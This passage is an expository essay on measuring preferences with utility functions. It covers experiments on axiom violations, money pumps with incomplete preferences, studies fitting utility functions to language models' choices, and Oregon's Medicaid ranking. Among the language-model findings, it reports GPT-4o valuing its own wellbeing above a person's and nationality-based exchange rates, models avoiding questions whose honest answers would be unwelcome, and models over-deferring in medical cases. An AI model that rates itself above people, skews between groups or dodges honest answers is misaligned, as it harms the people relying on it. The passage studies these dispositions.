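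Students who are asked whether their different answers make sense may suspect that they don't. To test whether students changed answers merely because they were asked to reconsider, Benjamin and colleagues also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed those answers only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for answers that conflicted, so being asked was not the only reason they changed. But students who took the question as a hint to be consistent would also have changed conflicting answers and kept matching ones. The format also explains part of the fall in cycles, since anyone who agreed to rank the options automatically removed the cycle.

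Some students chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed, greyed out, what could have happened earlier but hadn't. Unlike other inconsistencies, this one was just as common after they reconsidered. They may have felt that missed chances mattered. For example, someone who has narrowly lost a fortune may feel differently about a modest sum than someone who never had the chance of more.

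### A reason to pick the worse gamble

Herweg and colleagues wanted to give people a fair chance to reject the axioms. They chose gambles on which a sensible person might want to break a rule, often to avoid regret. In this one, a single random draw decides which column pays out:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

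Gambles X and Y each have a 20% chance of €30, but X has a 42% chance of €9 and Y only a 38% chance, so X is better. But someone who picks X and lands in the last column gets nothing, and knows that Y would have paid €30. A person who dreads that outcome may prefer Y.

The researchers asked 237 participants about four axioms, gave them gambles like this and then let them revise everything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to comply. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. With four axioms each, the participants supplied 948 cases:

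| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No violation | 561 |
| Mistake | 73 |
| Intentional violation | 167 |
| Unclear | 147 |

Of the 240 violations that the researchers could clearly classify as intentional or mistaken, 70% were intentional. Including the unclear cases, which also involved a violation at some stage, lowers that share to 43%. Among the clear cases, the intentional share was 45% for the rule against plainly worse gambles, 73% for transitivity, and 91% for a relative of independence. This last axiom says that a prize two gambles share with equal probability shouldn't affect the choice between them.

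Even the clear cases are open to question. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who likes making her own decisions may decline to let a rule choose for her even though she agrees with it. If she then breaks the rule by accident and clicks through the revision screens without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues will count her violation as intentional. Herweg and colleagues reply that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases and 3% of the mistakes, so inattention alone doesn't explain the intentional group. But people may have been inattentive in some of the other 71% of intentional cases.

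### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck found mostly mistakes and Herweg and colleagues mostly intentions, although the later experiment borrowed its three stages from the earlier one. The designs differed in several ways:

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on offer | Six axioms, their opposites and six meaningless rules | Four axioms |
| Average endorsement of the axioms | About 85% | 61% |
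| Who could revise | People who had endorsed a rule and then broken it | Everyone |
| How they revised | One violation at a time | All choices related to an axiom at once |
| Display of the gambles | Prizes and their chances | Also which prizes would occur together |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably who could revise. Someone who rejects an axiom and then breaks it is the clearest example of an intentional violator, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure left such people out of the revision stage. When Herweg and colleagues reanalysed their own data without the people who had initially rejected each axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom (from 73% to 43% for transitivity).

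The display seems to matter much less. Herweg and colleagues gave 112 more people the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's simpler format, which doesn't show what someone would miss by choosing wrongly. The intentional share for transitivity was 83%, and the shares for two of the other axioms also stayed close to those in the main experiment. The simpler format made the plainly worse gambles easy to spot, and nobody chose one. This suggests that some people in the main experiment hadn't noticed that Y was worse, but they may instead have been avoiding a regret that the simpler format hid.

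Control axioms may explain some of the remaining difference. Transitivity looks very attractive next to a rule that gives people the opposite of what they want, and this could have raised endorsement in the earlier experiment. But nobody has isolated the effect of the control axioms, of revising choices singly or together, or of the wording. Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that their choices were inconsistent with a "rule", while Herweg and colleagues described the axioms as "choice assistants" and only mentioned what each would have chosen.

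These results don't justify always correcting Anna's answers or always leaving them alone. A researcher should show her the conflict, give a reason for each way of resolving it, and let her keep both answers if she wants. It also helps to mix in some answers that don't conflict, and to ask again a few weeks later. If she changes an answer and sticks to the new one, he can use the new one. If she stands by a choice like gamble Y because she dreads regret, he can describe the outcomes more fully, so that "nothing, after missing €30" gets a lower number than "nothing". As with the last apple, he then has to know what else was on offer before he can give an outcome a number.

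### When a pay rise doesn't break the tie

Sometimes Anna's answers don't conflict, but she has no preference to report. Suppose she has job offers as a nurse and as a translator. She has thought about both and prefers neither. We might naturally conclude that she finds them equally good and give them the same number.

Philosophers test this with a small improvement, such as adding $500 a year to the nursing salary. Anna prefers nursing with the extra $500 to nursing without it. If the two original jobs were equally good to her, she would now prefer nursing to translating. But she still prefers neither, so she didn't find the original jobs equally good, and her preferences have a gap.

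The test can't rule out that Anna has a definite preference but can't yet identify it because she doesn't know what either job is like. An extra $500 wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, but a month in each job might, so a researcher should ask whether she could learn anything that would settle the matter. If she says she knows both jobs well and still can't rank them, a gap in her preferences is the better explanation.

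Anna could be vulnerable to a money pump too. Suppose she holds the nursing offer, and a recruiter proposes to swap it for the translating job. She doesn't prefer nursing, so she might agree. The recruiter then offers her the nursing job back at $500 a year less. She doesn't prefer translating to that, so she might agree again. She would then have the offer she started with, but at lower pay.

This pump is much weaker than Ben's, because Anna's preferences don't make her accept either swap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that people like her can protect themselves by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Having given up nursing at full pay, Anna would refuse it at $500 less and keep the translating job. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to choose something she likes less, as long as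 she can foresee the offers and plan ahead, and as long as she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. Ben, by contrast, could escape the waiter's second pump only by refusing something he preferred.

Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose, but he constructs one that he thinks does. Suppose the recruiter makes Anna up to four offers for her nursing job, and leaves when she accepts one:

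1. Nursing at $500 less
2. Nursing at $1,000 less
3. Translating at full pay
4. Translating at $500 less

She could keep her original job by refusing all four. But she foresees that she might accept the last offer, since she doesn't prefer nursing to it. To be safe, she would accept the third, which is better than the fourth and no worse than nursing. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between nursing at $1,000 less and translating, and she might take either. To guard against losing $1,000, she accepts the first offer and loses $500.

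The argument works only if Anna treats each choice as if her earlier refusals didn't matter. With Thornley's policy, she can safely refuse the first offer because she knows she won't accept the second, and refuse the third because she knows she won't accept the fourth. Gustafsson would object that an offer she can no longer take shouldn't influence her choice between the jobs that remain. That is a good objection to a policy that makes people give up something they want, but it has less force against one that only settles how Anna chooses when she has no preference. However, the policy does make her preferences harder to infer, because an observer who sees her refuse nursing at $500 less will think she prefers translating unless he knows what she turned down before.

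Thornley mainly argues against the claim, common in AI safety, that theorems prove any agent will lose out if it doesn't maximize expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and money-pump arguments need extra assumptions that someone can deny. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on Gustafsson's case against gaps. Gustafsson's argument against cycles like Ben's doesn't assume completeness.

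### Several utility functions instead of one

No single utility function can represent Anna's gap, because any two numbers are either equal or not. A set of functions can. Each function in the set ranks the jobs completely, and Anna prefers one job to another only when all the functions agree. Two are enough here:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 10 | 5 |
| Translating | 8 | 9 |
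| Nursing with the pay rise | 11 | 6 |

The first function ranks nursing higher and the second ranks translating higher, so Anna prefers neither. The pay rise adds 1 to nursing in both columns, but the functions still rank the jobs in opposite orders, as the small-improvement test requires. Both rank nursing with the rise above nursing without it, so Anna prefers nursing with the rise. If a larger rise added more than 4, both functions would rank nursing first. A researcher can therefore measure translating's lead in the second function by raising the nursing salary until Anna is sure she prefers nursing.

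This approach keeps most of what makes utility functions useful. Anna's preferences stay transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. She can also compare gambles. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that doesn't assume completeness. If a person's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the person weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility. Most importantly, this approach doesn't attribute to Anna a preference she would reject.

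When the functions in the set rank the jobs differently, an adviser can tell Anna which jobs to rule out but not which to take. Averaging the functions won't help, because their scales are arbitrary, as they were for the columns of Anna's table of gifts. The set is also harder to test than a single function. If it contains enough functions, they rank almost all options differently, so hardly any choice Anna made could count against the set. A researcher also has to ask many more questions to find out where her preferences stop.

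Using a set of functions can also lead to strange advice. Suppose Anna has a third offer, as a librarian, which scores 8.5 on the first function and 6 on the second. One function ranks this job above nursing and the other ranks it below, and the same is true for translating, so she doesn't prefer either of those jobs to it. But tossing a coin to choose between nursing and translating has an expected utility of 9 on the first function and 7 on the second, so both rank the coin toss above the librarian's job. Anna would rather toss the coin than become a librarian, although she doesn't prefer either of the coin's possible outcomes to being a librarian. She might accept this on reflection, or she might decide that a set of functions doesn't represent her either.

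### Values that don't fit on one scale

Some philosophers think we should expect gaps like Anna's in a person with several values. Ruth Chang holds that two careers can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. On her view, someone who faces such a choice can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. An adviser who filled the gap in advance would take that decision away from her.

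Joseph Raz went further in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them properly. On his view, someone who would name the sum for which she'd give up a friend has misunderstood friendship, rather than revealed an unusually precise utility function. If Raz is right, a survey that insists on a price gets a less faithful answer than one that accepts a refusal.

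Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on this tradition when they object that utility functions neglect values that may have no common measure. Matthieu Queloz, following Bernard Williams and others, similarly doubts that truths about value have to fit together the way facts about the physical world do. If two beliefs about the physical world conflict, at least one is wrong. But honesty and kindness can make incompatible demands on the same person without either being a mistake, and someone who removed the conflict by caring less about one of them would have lost something.

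The usual reply is that people have to act anyway. Anna can't take both jobs, and whatever she gives to one charity she can't give to another. This doesn't prove that she has a hidden exchange rate between her values, since she can choose without preferring. But choosing without one can be wasteful. Suppose that in spring she can pay either for ten people to learn to read or for one more person to reach sixty, and she picks the reading. In autumn she has the same choice, except that she can now pay for fifty people to learn to read, and she picks the longer life. Neither choice is unreasonable if she can't say how many readers a longer life is worth. But together they produce ten readers and one longer life, and the opposite choices would have produced fifty readers and one longer life.

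No waiter or recruiter tricked Anna, and anyone who makes many decisions separately could easily suffer this kind of loss. If she had known about both choices in advance, she could have avoided it by planning them together, or by settling on a rate and using it both times. She could have valued a longer life at five readers, thirty or a hundred and still avoided the waste, though each rate leads to different gifts. So she has a good reason to pick a rate before she starts giving. She needn't believe that she held it all along, and an adviser who writes it into her utility function should record that she could have picked another.

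## Checking the function against choices it was not fitted to: language models

A function fitted to Anna's past choices helps an adviser only if it also predicts her later ones. To test this, a researcher needs choices he did not use to fit the function, and people can supply only a limited number. They get tired, and they remember their earlier answers and try to match them. A language model will answer as many questions as the researcher can pay for. He can ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't affect it, show every pair of options in both orders, and write new options whenever he needs them. In one of the experiments below, each model answered about 420,000 questions, which would take a person more than a thousand hours at ten seconds a question.

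Researchers disagree about whether language models have values, but they can still use the models to test the method. If a function fits thousands of a model's answers and then fails to predict what the model does next, an adviser should be wary of a function that fits fifty of Anna's answers.

The easiest check uses held-out choices of the same kind, such as more of Anna's choices between charities. A harder check makes one of the options clearly better or worse. If Anna picks the food bank over the library, she should still pick it when the food bank starts serving better meals. The hardest check uses behaviour outside the choice task. If the function gives the food bank a much higher utility than the opera, Anna might sell more raffle tickets for the food bank than for the opera.

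### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, physicists discovering a new particle, or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not say that they had no preference. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

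They then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome an average utility and its own spread. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the most informative ones. The model has only about a thousand adjustable numbers, so it would fit badly if the answers followed no consistent ranking.

Utility functions fitted the choices of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found a correlation of −0.77 between a model's score and the error of the fit. Models with higher scores also gave more decisive answers and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model answered at random.

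Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. This is a generous reading, because many models in the earlier experiment on 16 values answered "equal" or "depends" when those options were available. Their results on gambles are harder to attribute to the question format. More capable models assigned gambles utilities closer to their expected utilities, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, they valued a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election at about the average of the utilities they assigned to wins by individual Democratic candidates.

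The researchers also trained a simple formula to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. It worked well for the larger models and hardly at all for the smallest. A mentalist could take this as evidence that the utilities correspond to something real inside the model, though it shows only that the internal activity contains information about the utilities, not that the model uses that information to decide.

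The main measure of coherence in this work is how closely the utilities fit the models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further by asking models open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of function to the choices of seven newer models and tested it on choices held out from the fitting. They used separate lists of outcomes for religions, animal species, countries and government policies. Outcomes on the first three lists were rescues, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of some nationality. On average, the functions predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and accuracy was at least 88.9% for every model on every list. The functions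 clearly pass this check, which is the least demanding one, although some of the choices were probably easy to predict because a model will usually save more lives rather than fewer.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues also used fitted utilities to work out how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. They asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve for each:

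U(N) = a × ln N + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b vary by country. The researchers get an exchange rate by finding the numbers of people at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. They report that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. By a similar calculation, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

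Two critics who post online as nostalgebraist and Olli argued that this framing was misleading, and a contributor to a later forum discussion, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, found their argument convincing. One objection is that the questions described two "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model preferred, without offering a trade between them. A model could read these as two pieces of news that might both be true. When a critic reworded the question so that the outcomes were clearly alternatives, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

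Mantas Mazeika replied that the new wording described different situations, so the utilities need not stay exactly the same. But Mazeika agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

The curve can also exaggerate small differences. In the 1993 survey about saving birds, the average offer rose by only $8 when there were a hundred times as many birds. Suppose the respondents would also have paid $8 more for swans than for ducks, whatever the number. The calculation would then make one swan worth a hundred ducks, but people could give those answers just because they like swans slightly more and take little notice of numbers. One rate in the published chart for named individuals is 6.4 × 10²¹, which can only come from extending a curve far beyond any sensible question.

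GPT-4o's answers favoured some nationalities, at least with the original wording. But the ten-to-one rate is a poor guide to what the model would do if it had to decide whom to save.

### Improving an option in seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied one feature of each to make a ladder of seven steps, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. One ladder might run from a deep recession to a barely noticeable one. A language model wrote the steps, human reviewers had the faulty ladders revised, and a second language model judged whether each step was an improvement. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

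The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model prefers milder recessions, then a milder recession should never win less often against, say, a pet parrot. Writing p₁ to p₇ for the win rates at the seven steps, the requirement is

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

One fall anywhere breaks it. Each model produced 3,000 such curves. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning, meaning that they did or didn't work through the question before answering:

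| Model | Curves that never reversed, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across the 16 versions tested, an average of 59.5% of curves never reversed. Yet when Ajayi and colleagues showed the models two steps from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model may choose the mild recession over the moderate one, the moderate one over the parrot, and the parrot over the mild one, which is a cycle that no utility function can fit.

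The failures are less serious than they sound, because one wrong step is enough to fail a curve. A curve has six steps up, and if each went wrong one time in twelve, independently of the others, about 59% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. They paired held-out comparisons in which the model had chosen the ladder's statement with ones in which it hadn't, and checked whether the formula had predicted a higher probability of that choice for the first than for the second. It had 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps. A model's choices therefore generally follow the improvements but often miss small ones.

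A flat curve never reverses, so a model that always picks the recession over the parrot, however deep the recession, passes every time. This may have raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. A version of GLM-4.5 without the training that turns a model into an assistant passed only 10.1% of the time, though its curves rose quite smoothly. The researchers calculated its win rates from the probabilities it gave each answer. Win rates this precise are almost never tied, so even a tiny dip counts as a reversal. Ajayi and colleagues add that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to distinguish.

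Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed on 68% of curves about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. But only four ladders covered life and species and only three covered personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could account for much of the difference.

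Reasoning improved five of the six models in the table, and it helped the GPT-5.4 models most, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they reasoned first.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In the experiments so far, a model's choices had no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 10 words or 20. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In the third, it chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers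 stopped the professional work after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the models weren't told this before they chose.

These choices are closer to revealed preferences than answers about parrots and recessions are. But a person who picks the longer job loses an evening, and nobody knows whether a model loses anything. Wang and colleagues take no position on that, and use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose.

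They found several such dispositions. Models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was dull, like converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when both jobs needed the same amount of writing. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the chess-style rating scale that Wang and colleagues use, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

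Wang and colleagues first let the models write about anything they liked, and 84% of the essays were contemplative pieces on subjects like memory and silence. They then wrote questions that would prompt similar essays and mixed them with the real questions. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to all other kinds. The models' free writing therefore predicted their choices, which looks like a pass on the hardest check. But some of the new questions' appeal may have been style, because the models also liked well-written questions and a language model had helped to write the new ones.

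### Why one study finds that capability helps and another doesn't

Wang and colleagues agree with Mazeika and colleagues that more capable models are more coherent. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models tended to have a lower rate of cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. In their table, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scores higher than the largest one, with or without reasoning, and a small, old model with 8 billion parameters scores slightly higher than the largest GPT-5.4 does with reasoning.

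Wang and colleagues counted cycles among questions from a fixed and varied list, while Ajayi and colleagues compared near neighbours and counted a single reversal among seven steps as a failure. Most items on a varied list are far apart in a model's ranking, so a model that can tell an appealing question from an unappealing one will form few cycles. It could rank parrots, mugs and recessions without any cycle and still put a recession and a slightly milder one in the wrong order. As with Allais's gambles, a researcher finds the conflict only by asking about the particular choices that produce it.

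Position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or second, also affects the two measures differently. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random and form many cycles. Ajayi and colleagues averaged over both orders, so with the same model each option would win half the time at every step, and the flat curves would all pass. Some of the weaker models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had strong position biases. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and was −0.25 for professional assignments, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a model which contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a model can learn to ignore the order of the options without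 acquiring settled values.

The range of models matters too. Wang and colleagues compared weak and strong models from ten companies. Ajayi and colleagues' evidence about size comes mainly from three versions of GPT-5.4, and they point out that companies often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Both findings can be true, because more capable models seem to rank very different things more clearly but still have trouble with small improvements.

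### Writing better for a better cause

After their functions had passed the check on held-out choices, Zhou and Ackerman tested the models' behaviour outside the choice task. They had the seven models produce persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models then judged which version was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

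Zhou and Ackerman ran the same contest with other changes to the prompt:

| Version being tested | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The top row is based on 8,400 pairs of texts, and its result is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. A plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none.

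Zhou and Ackerman rule out some simple explanations. The models had room to improve, since the plea improved their essays. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference either.

However, the models wrote worse when winning would do harm, so they do respond to what the sponsor promises, at least sometimes. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and this training may explain why the writing got worse.

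Alternatively, the models may have real preferences among causes but apply the same standard of work to all of them. A conscientious translator may care more about one client's charity than another's and still translate equally well for both, because she believes she owes both clients good work. Measuring the quality of her translations wouldn't reveal her preference. Similarly, the experiment can't distinguish a model like this from one that has no real preferences among the causes.

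Evidence from other kinds of behaviour is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers suggested that the models cared a good deal about the other player's payoff and about the environment, but they gave both less weight in the games.

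### Doctors' costs and a model's beliefs

A model may send a patient home because it assigns a low probability to illness or because it gives little weight to missing one. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such beliefs from preferences. They gave models medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and crying infants. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

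They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the model puts the probability of illness at 30%. The expected costs are

Diagnose: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Rule out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

Defer: 0.5

So the model should defer. As with other utilities, the unit is arbitrary, so only the ratios between the costs matter.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs gets right:

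| Model | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models describe their own priorities badly, often exaggerating how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Comparing these descriptions with the fitted function favors the function, though, because the researchers fitted it to the same decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. A function that assigns almost no penalty to deferring will reproduce that, but it contains little information about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

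The results in the right-hand column are the most impressive and the most awkward. Yamin and colleagues repeated back to each model the probability it had given in the other conversation. Under expected utility theory, this should not change the models' decisions, because they learn nothing new. But the models deferred less often, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. A cost function fits each set of decisions well, but the two functions differ.

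Yamin and colleagues used the original costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it were given accurate probabilities. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, but the refitting used the behaviour they wanted to predict.

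Predictions were better when the researchers left the probabilities unchanged and told the models which costs to use. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. The models usually moved towards the costs in the instructions, though some overshot and others moved the wrong way.

Models' stated probabilities seem more reliable than their stated costs. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models' decisions about whether to take on paid tasks were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict their behavior, in settings that include kidney disease screening and the party game Werewolf.

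### How far to trust a good fit

When a utility function predicts 94% of held-out choices, we can be confident in its predictions of further choices between similar options presented in the same way. If Anna's function does that well on pairs of local charities, an adviser can use it to guess how she would choose between two more, as long as he can assign them utilities. He can be fairly sure of his guess when the two are far apart in her ranking, but when they are close he should expect mistakes like those on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, and ask her.

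The good score doesn't justify using the function for a different kind of question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that, in tests of how well language models represent particular cultures, results changed with the format of the questions, and models' answers on some cultural dimensions poorly predicted their answers on others. The best held-out choices therefore differ from the ones used to fit the function in the same way the real decision will. If the adviser wants to know how Anna will divide a legacy, he should test the function on a few divisions of real money before relying on her choices between pairs. If she is likely to learn something new before she decides, he should also test it on people who have just learned something similar.

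A failure on the hardest check doesn't prove that the ranking is false. Anna may sell the same number of raffle tickets for the opera as for the food bank and still prefer the food bank. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that seemingly bad preferences in a language model are not necessarily dangerous, because they don't motivate it. That is some comfort to a charity that uses the model to write its grant proposals, but less to a foundation that asks the model which proposals to fund, because the model's choice is then the behaviour that matters.

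## Checking whether people accept what the function recommends: health care and kidneys

A function may predict Anna's choices well and still recommend something she would reject. Checking this requires working out what it recommends and showing her. Around 1990, Oregon ran this test, not quite intentionally, on a function built from the answers of a thousand residents. More recently, researchers have built functions from people's judgements about who should get a kidney, and have asked how settled those judgements are.

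### Ranking every treatment in Oregon

Medicaid uses federal and state money to pay for the health care of low-income Americans. In 1989 Oregon's legislature voted to extend it to everyone below the poverty line, and to fund this by covering fewer treatments. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) puts the number of newly eligible people at about 118,000. The commission's eleven volunteers, five of them doctors, had to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then pay for as many as it could, starting at the top.

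To compare a hip replacement with a course of antibiotics, the commission measured both in well-years. A year in good health counts as 1, a year dead as 0, and a year in poor health as a number in between. Those numbers came from a telephone survey, which the Office of Technology Assessment (1992), a research agency of the US Congress, describes in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*. Interviewers asked 1,001 residents to imagine 23 symptoms and six combinations of physical and social limitations as permanent, and to score each from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). Someone who gave 90 to the best possible state and 72 to having trouble talking contributed a loss of (90 − 72)/100, or 0.18. The average loss was 0.055 for wearing glasses, 0.455 for trouble with alcohol or drugs, and 0.560 for having to stay in bed or in a wheelchair that somebody else controls.

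Doctors then estimated how likely each outcome was with and without treatment, mostly from experience, because few conclusive studies existed. Weighting the outcomes by these probabilities gave an expected quality of life with treatment and another without it. The difference was the treatment's gain. The commission's first ranking used the ratio

cost per well-year = cost ÷ (gain × duration in years)

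and put treatments with a low ratio first. These invented figures show what can happen:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain | Duration | Well-years | Cost per well-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $40 | 0.1 | 5 years | 0.5 | $80 |
| Removing an infected appendix | $5,000 | 1 | 50 years | 50 | $100 |

The appendix operation does a hundred times as much good as capping a tooth but costs 125 times as much, so capping a tooth ranks higher. For $5,000, the state could cap 125 teeth and produce 62.5 well-years, or pay for one appendix operation that saves a life and produces 50.

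The real list, from 1990, had the same problem. It ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding) about as high as dental caps. People ridiculed the list, and the commissioners themselves found such rankings impossible to defend.

### Seventeen categories and a test of reasonableness

The commissioners stopped basing the list on cost per well-year and instead sorted treatments into 17 categories. They scored each category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and its place in a basic package of care. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and restore full health, such as removing an infected appendix, came first. Fillings for tooth decay fell into the tenth category, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. Within most categories, the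 commissioners ranked treatments by gain and ignored cost. Finally, they moved items by hand when a position failed what they called a "reasonableness" test. The finished list had 709 lines.

It is unclear how much the public's function still affected the order after this. The commission called the gain from treatment second only to the categories in importance, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that it did little to determine the order. The commissioners consulted the public about the categories through 47 community meetings and 12 hearings. But the meetings produced 13 unranked values, such as prevention and equity, and the commissioners decided what these implied.

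So the people who rejected the first list were not the people whose answers had produced it. The survey's respondents had scored health states one at a time, without comparing a capped tooth with an appendix operation. Most would probably have rejected that comparison too. Still, an average can hide deep disagreement. If half of a group scores life in a wheelchair at 0 and the other half scores it at 100, the average is 50, which represents nobody's view.

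The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* defends the changes made by hand because cost-effectiveness should be only one consideration. It cites work by Jonathan Oberlander and colleagues, who found that Oregon excluded very few services in the end and saved only about 2%. Adjusting a list by hand is sensible if the commissioners can give a reason that applies to other treatments. If they just correct each awkward result as they notice it, people may accept the list, but their acceptance is not evidence that the function represents anyone's values.

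### Why the federal government refused

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, and in 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration refused it, saying that the plan could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Federal officials objected that the survey measured how the general public imagined life with a disability, and that the plan therefore valued disabled people's lives less.

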